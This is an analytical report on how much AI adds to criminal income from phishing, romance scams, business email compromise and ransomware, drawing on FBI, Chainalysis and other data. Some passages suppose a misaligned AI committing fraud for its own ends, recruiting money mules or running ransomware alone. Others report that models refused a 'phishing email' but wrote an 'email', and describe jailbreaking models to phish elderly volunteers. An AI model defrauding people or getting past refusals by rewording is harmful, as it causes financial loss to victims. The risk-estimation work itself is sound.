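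An AI working for itself has no wage to cover, so it breaks even when revenue equals the 5-cent cost:

0.538 × share of clicks that pay × $136 = $0.05

The share comes to about 0.07 per cent, or one payment for every 2,700 emails. A human operator would need about 0.86 per cent. Even if recalls and laundering took half of each payment, the AI would need only 0.14 per cent. The estimate also leaves out the work of turning a click into a payment, so Heiding and colleagues think their profit estimates are too high.

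The estimate probably exaggerates AI's advantage over human experts as well. It counts 30 minutes of expert work for each recipient, which gives a loss of $31 an hour. In the trial, however, the experts sent the same email to about 25 people. Dividing the 30 minutes among them gives a profit of about $52 an hour, not far below the AI's $66. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to work less well on a larger, more varied group, where tailoring would matter more.

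The return of $1.72 per email also cannot hold as the number of emails grows. At that rate, sending one email a week to every American adult would bring in about $24 billion a year, more than all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. People would stop clicking, and email providers would block the senders.

Better filters could remove the profit much sooner. A filter that stopped just over 97 per cent of the emails would push average revenue below the 5-cent cost. When Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a detector, it missed 10 of 53 ordinary phishing emails and none of the 301 written by AI. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 15 per cent. Criminals can also use the same models to rewrite an email until it gets through.

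### Later experiments

A later trial produced far fewer clicks. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11 per cent) clicked, one for every 22 emails. At that click rate and with the same assumed payments, an email would bring in 14 cents instead of $1.72. A human who spent a minute on each email would then lose money. To break even, an AI would need about 0.8 per cent of clicks to lead to a payment.

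The two trials differ in too many ways to show why the rate fell. The later emails used templates instead of detailed research on each person, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email. The trial also had no group that received emails written by people, so it does not show what AI added.

One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently almost lost money to a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The conversion rate in the profit estimate has to account for transactions that banks decline.

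*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages with four levels of personal detail. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9 per cent of cases. On a scale of 0 to 100, messages with the most personal detail scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness than those with the least, a modest gain beside the average score of 60.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants who saw real phishing emails rated them an average of 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones. Those who saw AI-written phishing rated it slightly less suspicious than harmless email, by 0.36 points. The participants were answering a survey and had no money at stake, so neither experiment shows how many would have paid.

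*Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a 2024 study of phishing between colleagues in which AI-written emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

Real phishers seem to use AI mostly for the first message. *PiMRef* (2025) reports signs of AI in the text and images of phishing emails. But when the researchers replied, posing as cautious recipients, the senders rarely put any effort into answering. Many phishers had therefore not yet automated their replies, the step where AI would save the most labour.

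### How much help models give

The experiments above used AI to do a fraudster's work. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models would explain how to do it. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) covers romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. Each test put 12 fixed questions to a model, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. Some versions of the questions were openly criminal, and others pretended to have a harmless purpose. The tests produced 20,088 graded answers from 14 models.

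Another model, GPT-4.1, graded each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 6 (a tool that could carry out the task almost unaided). For practical usefulness, 88.5 per cent of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning they were refusals or gave only general information. Only 5.6 per cent scored 4 or more, meaning they contained material ready for use. Asking under a harmless pretext raised the average score by 0.86 points.

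Two models with their safeguards removed gave ready-to-use material in 22.5 per cent of their answers. One of them, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, scored higher than the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how often models refuse, and are weak evidence of what they could do. Refusals would not limit a misaligned AI that committed fraud for its own ends.

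According to the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the most useful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter) with weak or missing safeguards. But if each version of each model was tested the same number of times, the two models stripped of their safeguards can account for only about a quarter of those answers, and ordinary models must have supplied most of the rest.

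Mai and colleagues conclude that text models give criminals little extra help unless the criminals make a serious effort to get around the safeguards. The researchers tried only simple methods of getting around them, did not test images, audio or video, and had experts estimate what a web search would have found. The newest models they tested date from 2025.

A scam company also needs little of this help, because it already has scripts. Gressel and colleagues found that workers at such companies use AI mainly to write and translate messages. These requests look innocent, so models rarely refuse them. In the 2024 phishing trial, most models refused to write a "phishing email" but agreed when asked for an "email". The tests therefore measure how much AI can teach a novice, but AI's main value to an existing gang is the labour it saves.

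### Complaints that mention AI

In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that it classed as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These were 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. The bureau did not track AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so the figures cannot show a trend.

A complaint counts as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI. That includes complaints from victims who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" that may have contained no AI. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) found that 17 per cent of crypto scams with active websites claimed to sell AI products. The count could also include complaints from people who mention asking a chatbot whether they had been scammed.

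The count also misses many cases, because victims usually don't notice that a model is writing to them, just as most volunteers in the romance-scam trial didn't. The FBI notes that total investment losses exceeded $8 billion, and takes the gap between this and the $632 million as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The FBI is probably right, though the gap would look the same if most scammers did not use AI. The insiders' accounts of using ChatGPT in their daily work are better evidence.

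If AI made each scam more lucrative, complaints that mention AI should show larger losses than others of the same type. The FBI's figures on this are mixed.

| Crime | Average loss where the complaint mentions AI | Average loss in all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Romance and similar scams | $30,400 | $40,100 |
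| Technical support scams | $33,900 | $44,700 |

The business email average comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large payments could explain it. Victims are also more likely to notice AI in a fake celebrity video, which may look odd afterwards, than in a well-written message. The differences may therefore reflect which victims noticed AI rather than how AI affected their losses.

In TRM's own data, the share of scam reports that mention AI has grown about 25-fold since 2022. About half of this growth comes from victims who used tools such as ChatGPT to look into a scam. Reports in which AI was part of the scam grew about 13-fold, but these include scams that merely advertised AI. The growth also doesn't show how common AI now is in scams, since a rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent and one from 5 to 65 per cent are both 13-fold.

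TRM's index of criminal AI use rose from 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. The index combines how common AI is in each type of crime, how many stages of the crime use it and how advanced that use is. A gang that starts using AI at another stage raises the score even if it earns no more. TRM also reports that losses to AI scams rose about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but warns that the increase started from a very small base and reflects one unusually large report.

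Two other figures are more informative about income. The number of romance-baiting scams that TRM Labs tracks grew by 164 per cent in a year, while losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI grew by only 24 per cent in 2025. The figures cover different periods and victims, and one gang can run many scams. Even so, one would expect this contrast if AI made scams cheaper to launch but left them competing for much the same money.

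### Payments to AI vendors

Chainalysis has produced the most widely quoted estimate of what AI adds to criminal income. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), submitted to a US Senate committee, reports that scams with blockchain payments to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams without such payments. The vendors, many of them Chinese-language sellers on Telegram, offer face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

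The comparison does not show that AI caused the difference, because bigger operations can afford more tools of every kind. Suppose that AI tools have no effect, and that 100 large operations take $5 million each while 900 small ones take $500,000 each. If 60 of the large operations and 45 of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers take an average of $3.1 million and the others $700,000, which is almost the same gap that Chainalysis found.

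Burns Koven gives similar comparisons for other purchases. Scams that used phishing kits (ready-made packages for building fake websites) were 688 times as "effective" in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. No kit could plausibly multiply a gang's income by 688, so most of that gap must come from differences between the gangs. Much of the smaller gap for AI probably does too.

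But if AI does raise income, the AI users that Chainalysis misses make the measured gap too small. Burns Koven says many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which leave no trace on a blockchain. Chainalysis would count a gang that pays for ChatGPT by card as having no link to an AI vendor.

The daily figures suggest that the operations with AI links received more payments of about the same size. Their median revenue was $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for the rest, and they received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 per transfer in the first group and $133 in the second, though this is a rough check because it divides a median by an average. The similar sizes give little support to Burns Koven's view that AI also makes the larger scams more persuasive, but more persuasive scammers might win more victims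 rather than larger payments.

Chainalysis compared different operations rather than following the same ones before and after they bought AI tools. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* nevertheless treats the gap as an effect of AI, describing "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them".

### What would isolate AI's effect

Following the same operations over time would give a much better estimate, and Chainalysis may already have the data to do it. The blockchain records when an operation first paid an AI vendor. Analysts could compare the change in its income after that date with the change over the same months at similar operations that bought AI tools later. If the first operation's income rose from $4,000 to $6,000 a day while the later buyers' rose from $4,000 to $5,000, AI would have added about $1,000 a day. The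 estimate would still be too high if operations tend to buy AI tools when they are about to expand anyway.

Sudden losses of access to a model would avoid that problem, because gangs don't choose when they happen. OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks that used its models. If scam income fell after such a disruption or during a long outage, the size of the fall would indicate how much the gangs depended on the model. If they quickly switched to another model, the fall would understate AI's effect on their income.

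An experiment could also safely measure payments by using the researchers' own money. Participants could receive $50 to keep or invest, then talk to either a person or an AI that tried to persuade them to hand it over. The amounts would be small, but handing over money is closer to what happens in fraud than clicking a link.

Any study of AI's effect on fraud should measure persuasion and volume separately, since an AI could send ten times as many messages without making any of them more convincing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which models the risk from AI-assisted attacks, considers both the success of phishing and the number of attacks. It draws on earlier studies of what models can write and build and, like them, lacks evidence on payments.

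Chainalysis has also found that since about 2022, payments to romance-baiting scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday, even after adjustment for trends and seasons. The size of the drop could indicate how much human labour scams still need. If AI, which can run through the holiday, were replacing the workers, the drop should shrink from year to year. It might not disappear completely, because the launderers who handle the money may take the week off too.

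## Business email compromise: large payments and a short time to recall them

Business email compromise (BEC) brings in about as much per complaint as investment fraud, roughly $120,000, but usually through one payment instruction instead of weeks of conversation. The instruction may seem to come from a supplier with new bank details, a chief executive with an urgent deal or a lawyer handling a house purchase. The victim sends the money to an account the criminal controls. According to the FBI, 86 per cent of the transactions that BEC victims reported in 2025 were bank transfers.

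Bank transfers suit the criminal because they can be very large. But the bank can freeze the money until it leaves the receiving account, so the criminal has to move it on before the victim notices and the banks respond.

### Slow growth since 2021

The yearly figures below come from the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and the bureau's report for 2025.

| Year | BEC losses | Complaints | Average loss | Share of all reported losses |
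|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.40 billion | 19,954 | $120,100 | 35% |
| 2022 | $2.74 billion | 21,832 | $125,600 | 27% |
| 2023 | $2.95 billion | 21,489 | $137,100 | 24% |
| 2024 | $2.77 billion | 21,442 | $129,200 | 17% |
| 2025 | $3.05 billion | 24,768 | $123,000 | 15% |

BEC losses rose by 27 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while all losses reported to the FBI tripled and investment fraud losses grew sixfold. American prices rose by nearly a fifth, so BEC losses grew by about 7 per cent in real terms. Almost all of the 27 per cent increase came from additional complaints, since the average loss rose by 2 per cent.

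The way the FBI classifies complaints does not explain the slow growth in BEC. Each complaint gets only one crime type, so some frauds on house buyers may be counted under real estate instead of BEC. But adding all real estate fraud to BEC in both years gives growth of 21 per cent, which is lower than for BEC alone.

A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of fraud draw on different sources of money. Investment scams gave criminals access to retirement savings, whereas BEC can only capture payments that an organisation or a house buyer was going to make or could plausibly make, and criminals were already exploiting these heavily in 2021. A finance department that has lost $100,000 this way will also probably check the next request more carefully.

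The trend in losses is also evidence against a large effect from AI-written email. Chatbots that write fluent business English have been cheap since late 2022, yet BEC losses in 2025 were only 3 per cent higher than in 2023. Complaints rose by 15 per cent over the same period, while the average loss fell. This is consistent with AI helping criminals send more plausible requests but not obtain larger payments. Complaints that mention AI account for about $30 million of the 2025 losses, but that total leaves out many cases in which criminals used AI.

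### How a recall works, and how often it succeeds

A victim who notices the fraud should immediately ask their own bank to recall the payment and file a complaint with the FBI. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, if the case meets certain criteria, the bureau's Recovery Asset Team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks the bank to freeze the account. If the money has already moved to another bank, the team can pursue it there.

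International recalls have stricter conditions. According to Varnum's *IC3 Internet Crime Report Reveals Intensifying Cyberthreats in 2023*, the transfer must be for at least $50,000 and no more than 72 hours old. Someone must also have started a recall through SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks.

| Year | Cases | Money sent | Money frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
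| 2023 | 3,008 | $758 million | $538 million | 71% |
| 2024 | 3,020 | $848 million | $562 million | 66% |
| 2025 | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |
| 2025, domestic only | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| 2025, international only | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |

International transfers explain part of the fall in the success rate, because the team took them on only in April 2024. But the domestic rate for 2025 is still ten percentage points below the 2023 rate. The mix of crimes has also changed. Most cases used to be BEC, but in 2025 the team handled more technical support scams and more account takeovers, in which a criminal gets into a victim's bank account. A single takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous payments to different accounts, and these payments are harder to freeze than one large transfer. So the falling rate doesn't prove that BEC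 payments have become harder to recall.

The team also tries to recall only a minority of BEC payments. Even if all 3,900 cases in 2025 had been BEC, they would equal 16 per cent of the year's BEC complaints, and the frozen money would equal 22 per cent of BEC losses. These figures exclude payments that banks recall without the FBI's help.

Criminals don't always move the money quickly. In March 2024 property buyers realised two days after sending $956,342 that the instructions were false, and the FBI still stopped all but about $1,300 of it. That September, criminals in another case received $6.7 million and immediately wired about $1.6 million of it to Spain and China, but the receiving bank froze the other $5.1 million.

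Even a successful recall can leave the criminals with millions of dollars. When a construction organisation in New York lost $50 million in March 2023, the FBI froze about $45.9 million, or 92 per cent, in three banks. The remaining $4 million is 33 times the average BEC loss. The FBI publicises these cases as successes, so the usual result is probably worse for the victim.

### The Hong Kong video call

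Hong Kong was the most common foreign destination for fraudulent wire transfers reported to the FBI in 2024. It was also the site of the best-known fraud using a deepfake, a video or voice recording that AI has altered or generated to imitate someone. The victim was Arup, a London-based design firm with over 18,000 employees (Fortune, 2024).

In January 2024 an employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain, who invited him to a video conference about confidential transactions. He had doubts but put them aside. On the call he saw what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, he then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five local bank accounts within a week.

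The criminals used simpler technology than this result suggests. In The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024), Hong Kong's security chief explains that they had recorded the conference in advance, using public video clips of the officer. The employee never had a conversation with the fake officer. The criminals gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by text message.

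Business Insider reported that the employee discovered the fraud after about a week, when he contacted headquarters. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). By then it was probably too late to freeze much of the money.

There seems to be no public figure for how much Arup recovered, but its accounts suggest that it got little or nothing back. Building, a British trade magazine, reports that Arup's 2024 accounts include a £25 million charge for the fraud. The transfers were worth about £20 million at the time, so the charge probably includes other costs, such as the investigation. A large recovery would normally appear as an exceptional item, but the 2025 accounts contain none for the fraud and describe the incident as resolved.

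Singapore Police Force's *Singapore and Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 in a Scam* (2025) describes a similar fraud a year later, but this time the police recovered about the whole payment. An employee joined a video conference with a deepfaked chief executive and sent $499,000 to a local company's account. The criminals moved over $494,000 of it to Hong Kong. The next day they asked for another $1.4 million, which made the employee suspicious, and he alerted the bank. The $670,000 in the title is in Singapore dollars.

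The second request may have been worth the risk. Suppose the criminals would have kept the $499,000 if they had stopped, and would lose all of it if the request failed. Asking for another $1.4 million then raises their expected takings if the chance of success is above about 26 per cent, because 0.26 × $1.4 million is about equal to 0.74 × $499,000. Such odds are plausible, since Arup's employee complied repeatedly for a week.

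### Receiving accounts and money mules

Each fraudulent transfer needs an account to receive it. Gangs in Hong Kong recruit many money mules through fake job advertisements on social media that offer quick cash for access to a bank account, according to The Standard's *HK sees 30pc surge in money laundering cases* (2025). Prosecutors there filed 1,484 charges in 2024, up from a few hundred the year before, and courts have lengthened sentences for people who rent out or sell their accounts.

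The five accounts in the Arup case received an average of $5.1 million each, far more than most mule accounts handle. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that one syndicate used more than 500 accounts to launder HK$118 million, an average of at most $30,000 per account. Yu's *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud* describes a case involving about $370,000 for each person arrested. Accounts that can receive millions of dollars without alarming the bank are probably scarce, and many may belong to companies.

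Criminals can't safely reuse an account after a fraud comes to light. In March 2025 a house buyer in Missouri sent over $1.3 million to an account whose owner was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI got the account frozen. The next month a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, which then recalled the money.

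An AI would face the same shortage of accounts. It could recruit mules through advertisements, as gangs do, or try to open accounts with false identities. In 2023 Hong Kong police broke up a syndicate suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for loans online, but the loans came to only about $26,000. An AI could also direct payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. The FBI noted in 2023 that BEC criminals were increasingly using accounts held for exchanges and payment processors, from which they could disperse the money quickly.

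### Checks before payment, and the number of payers

The simplest defence is to confirm payment requests by telephone. The FBI advises organisations to call a number they have already verified, never one given in the message. A better deepfake does not defeat this check, because the call goes to the real supplier or executive. If the share of companies that always call back rose from 50 to 95 per cent, the share open to the fraud would fall from 50 to 5 per cent, and a criminal would need ten times as many attempts to earn the same amount.

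Rules that require a second person to approve large payments also help, because the criminal has to deceive both people or forge an approval. Arup says the criminals used fake signatures as well as fake voices and images, so they may have had to get past such a rule. Criminals ask for secrecy and speed to discourage checks, and a supposedly confidential deal gives an employee a reason not to consult colleagues.

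The number of organisations that can send millions of dollars is also limited. About six million American businesses have employees, but only around 20,000 employ 500 people or more. Much of the income comes from a few very large payments. In the 69 cases Ma reports in *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts*, losses totalled just over HK$214 million, and a single payment by a senior director accounted for HK$134 million, or 63 per cent.

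An AI could write to all 20,000 large American companies in a day. If one in 1,000 paid $1 million, the AI would take in $20 million. A second round would reach the same finance departments, and many of them would have been warned by then. Better hacking might help more than better writing, because a criminal who can read a company's email knows which payments are due and can send false instructions just before the company pays.

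### What 1 per cent of the losses would leave

One per cent of the BEC losses reported in 2025 is $30.5 million, or about 248 average payments. A scam company with 300 workers takes in about that much in a year. An operation that stole $30.5 million this way could keep more or less of it depending on the share recalled.

| Assumption | Share recalled | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| Banks recall nothing | 0% | $30.5 million |
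| All the money the FBI froze in 2025 came from BEC | 22% | $23.7 million |
| The FBI's success rate applies to every payment | 58% | $12.7 million |
| Every recall goes as well as the New York one | 92% | $2.5 million |

These amounts are based on the assumption that reported losses include money that banks later froze, and launderers would still take their fee from what is left. The most likely result is between $13 million and $24 million, because the FBI tries to recall only some payments, while banks recall others on their own. Most of the losses are American. If they were scaled to the world economy, as Lukosiute and colleagues did for other cybercrime, a 1 per cent share would be worth about $116 million before recalls.

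To receive $30.5 million a year, the operation would need about 1,000 accounts if each handled $30,000, or six if each handled as much as those in the Arup case.

Moving money faster could be worth more to an AI than writing better emails. If faster transfers cut the share of money recalled from 58 to 22 per cent, the operation would keep another $11 million a year without deceiving any more companies. But the receiving bank can delay a large outgoing payment, and an account that receives $1 million and tries to send it abroad within minutes is likely to attract attention.

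## Ransomware: why attacks rose faster than income

Ransomware victims usually pay in bitcoin, so they cannot ask a bank to recall the money, as a company that has paid a false invoice can. But they know they are paying criminals, and the main limit on the criminals' income is that victims can refuse. To put pressure on victims, gangs list them on leak sites and threaten to publish their stolen data. The number of listings is the usual measure of attacks.

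### Payments, victims and the share who pay

Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransoms paid in 2025, 8 per cent less than in 2024, although gangs listed 50 per cent more victims (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). The table compares early counts of each year's payments with the latest ones, from MEXC's *Ransomware Payments Drop to $820M in 2025 Despite Record Attacks* (2026). The early counts for 2020 and 2021 come from Jacqueline Burns Koven's Senate testimony (2022). The shares of victims who paid come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and the 2025 listings come from Poddar's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026).

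| Year | Early count | Latest count | Victims who paid | Victims listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $694 million | $997 million | – | – |
| 2021 | $712 million | $1,086 million | – | – |
| 2022 | About $457 million | $637 million | 79% | – |
| 2023 | $1,100 million | $1,230 million | 72% | – |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | 64% | About 5,300 |
| 2025 | $820 million | – | 29% | Nearly 8,000 |

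The early count of ransomware payments for 2022 works out at about $457 million. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* gives $567 million, but Chainalysis had by then raised its figure by 24 per cent, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

Ransomware income fell by 27 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to the latest totals. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's FinCEN, adds up the suspicious payments that financial firms reported. Its total also fell over that period, by a third, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million.

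The further 8 per cent fall in 2025 is probably not real, because it comes from comparing the first count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024. The first counts for the two years are almost the same, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. Ransom income therefore fell sharply in 2024 and then stayed about level.

The number of listings is less reliable, because the gangs write the lists. Arete, a company that responds to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied other gangs' lists. Chainalysis seems to calculate the share of victims who paid by comparing payments with listings, so these extra listings may exaggerate the one-year drop in that share from 64 to 29 per cent.

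Other sources also find that a low share of victims pay. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) gives about 23 per cent, down from 85 per cent in 2019. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the company's cases in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. Coveware helps victims respond and negotiate, so it sees only companies that have hired professional help, which may make them more likely to refuse to pay. A survey by the security company Proofpoint, however, found that 54 per cent of victims worldwide pay, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

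Taken at face value, the 2025 figures mean that the number of victims rose by 50 per cent and the share who paid fell to 45 per cent of its previous level. About a third fewer victims therefore paid. Total income fell by only 8 per cent, so the average payment must have risen by about 36 per cent.

The median payment that Chainalysis traced rose much more, from $12,738 to $59,556. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes this to gangs focusing on larger victims, but the founder of eCrime.ch, which supplied the listings, sees a shift towards smaller ones. If small victims have stopped paying, the median would rise even if nobody paid more than before, so both could be right about attacks. Sophos (2026), a security company, found that the median fell from $1 million to $769,000.

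### What the 2026 figures add

Attacks have kept rising. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) reports that gangs listed 2,122 victims in the first quarter of 2026. Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports a record 2,830 in the third quarter. That was about 75% more than a year earlier.

The share of victims who pay has stayed near its lowest level, but the payments may have grown. The average payment that Coveware reported rose from about $377,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.03 million in the third quarter of 2026. If payments had grown that much across all ransomware attacks, total income would have risen steeply.

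Coveware's sample is too small to establish that ransomware income rose in 2026. The percentages in its second-quarter report, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), are all consistent with a total of 99 cases. If a fifth of those victims paid, the average payment of $1.88 million was calculated from about 20 payments, and a single ransom of $20 million would account for more than half of the money paid. No total for 2026 is available yet, and a rise is quite possible.

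### Why the FBI's total is too low

The FBI's total for ransomware in 2025 was $32 million. FinCEN counted 23 times as much in 2024. One American company, Change Healthcare, paid a ransom of $22 million in 2024, equal to more than two-thirds of the FBI's total for 2025.

Missing amounts and reports made to field offices explain only part of the gap. Many companies probably contact the police before they have decided whether to pay, and a company that has paid for secrecy has little reason to file a complaint. FinCEN's figures depend less on victims coming forward, because banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial firms have to report suspicious payments. The figures include some attempted payments, but these could hardly explain a 23-fold difference.

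### Developers, affiliates and broken promises

In most large ransomware operations, developers write the software and run the leak site, while affiliates break into victims' networks and usually keep about 80 per cent of each ransom. The affiliates have to trust the developers to pay them, and victims have to believe that paying will get their files back or keep their data private.

LockBit was one of the largest of these operations until February 2024, when British, American and other police seized its servers. The servers still held data that victims had paid LockBit to delete. Police also obtained records of 194 affiliates, and Britain's National Crime Agency said that up to 114 of them seemed never to have received a ransom.

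LockBit relaunched but never recovered its position. It listed fewer victims each quarter in 2026 and fell out of the ten most active groups, according to Pogorelec. Researchers suggest that affiliates who had moved to rivals during the disruption did not want to return.

ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, collapsed because its developers apparently robbed an affiliate. The FBI had disrupted the group in December 2023. Two months later, an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, and its owner paid a $22 million ransom. The affiliate complained on a criminal forum that the developers had kept it all. The developers then posted a false notice saying that police had seized their site, and disappeared. The affiliate said he still had the stolen data, and another gang, RansomHub, later demanded a second payment for it.

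The theft was tempting because it brought the developers roughly six months' income at once. FinCEN counted about $395 million in payments to ALPHV from January 2022, or $15 million a month until the group closed in March 2024. If the developers' share was 20 per cent, they earned about $3 million a month, so the affiliate's $17.6 million was worth almost six months of work. Honest dealing would have paid better only if they expected to stay in business for longer than that, which they had reason to doubt because the FBI had already got into their systems.

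An AI that did both jobs would keep the whole ransom, a quarter more than an affiliate gets, and would have no partner who could cheat it. But it would still have to convince victims that it keeps its promises, and a new gang has no record of doing so.

### Why fewer victims pay

Police action probably explains much of the fall in income in 2024, by reducing the size of ransoms rather than the number of payers. Only 176 of the 7,395 reports in FinCEN's data concerned victims who had not paid, so the number of incidents is close to the number of payers. The number of incidents fell by 2 per cent in 2024, while the average amount per incident fell from about $728,000 to $497,000. ALPHV and LockBit had received more than a quarter of the money in the data, so disrupting them could have removed many of the largest ransoms.

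Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (2025) explains that police mostly target infrastructure and core groups, while affiliates quickly join other gangs or start their own. Google Cloud found that two established groups, Qilin and Akira, filled the gap left by the disrupted gangs. Police action therefore does less to explain why victims became more likely to refuse to pay.

Better backups are a more direct reason, because a company that can restore its files does not need to pay for a decryption key. Arete credits backups and software that detects intruders. Gangs have also moved from locking data towards only stealing it, as one would expect if backups had weakened their main threat. Backups cannot stop a gang from publishing stolen data, but victims refuse to pay even more often when that is the only threat. In the second quarter of 2026, 15 per cent of Coveware's clients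 in such cases paid.

Distrust explains those refusals better. Suppose a leak would cost a company $2 million, including $1.5 million in legal fees and customer notices that it would owe even if it paid the ransom. Paying can save it at most $500,000. The gang's promise not to leak the data is therefore worth $250,000 if the gang has a 50% chance of keeping it, and $50,000 if the chance is 10%.

Victims have good reason to think that paying is unlikely to protect them. The data found on LockBit's servers is one example, and Coveware describes another, a theft from the software company Klue in June 2026. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. Later that year, leaked messages from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep the attacks on them secret. In Proofpoint's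 survey, 22 per cent of the British organisations that paid faced another demand.

American companies cannot legally pay people on the Treasury's sanctions list, which has included LockBit's leader since May 2024. This gives their lawyers a strong reason to advise against paying, but gangs can change their names, and a victim may not know who is behind an attack. Chainalysis lists regulatory scrutiny among the causes of the decline but does not measure its effect.

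Outright bans on ransom payments cover too few victims to explain much of the gap between attacks and income. North Carolina and Florida forbid public bodies from paying ransoms, and in July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The industries that paid most in FinCEN's data were financial services, healthcare and manufacturing, which are largely private in the United States. A ban might reduce payments more than attacks, because gangs tend to attack whoever is exposed rather than target particular sectors.

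The evidence is thinnest on the effect of insurers. They can discourage ransom payments by requiring customers to keep good backups, or encourage payments by covering the ransom. Trent (2026) argues in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* that insurance has helped turn extortion into a lasting business. The share of victims who pay has fallen, which suggests that other factors have outweighed any encouragement from insurance, but it doesn't show whether insurers' requirements were one of those factors.

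### Do cheaper attacks bring in more money?

The gang Cl0p has run several campaigns in which it used a single flaw in widely used software to steal data from many organisations, then demanded money from each. These campaigns show whether more victims mean more income. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates their results from the company's own cases.

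| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share who paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | About 25% | At least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded | Few, if any |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest of the five | Few |

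The MOVEit campaign hit about 20 times as many organisations as the GoAnywhere one, but only two or three times as many paid. In the Oracle campaign, the data was often sensitive and victims generally couldn't work out what Cl0p had taken. Coveware thinks those conditions would have led many to pay in 2021.

Attackers who lock files can still profit from a high volume of attacks. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the ransomware group Akira's cheap, frequent attacks on medium-sized companies. Akira generally demands smaller ransoms, but an above-average share of its victims pay.

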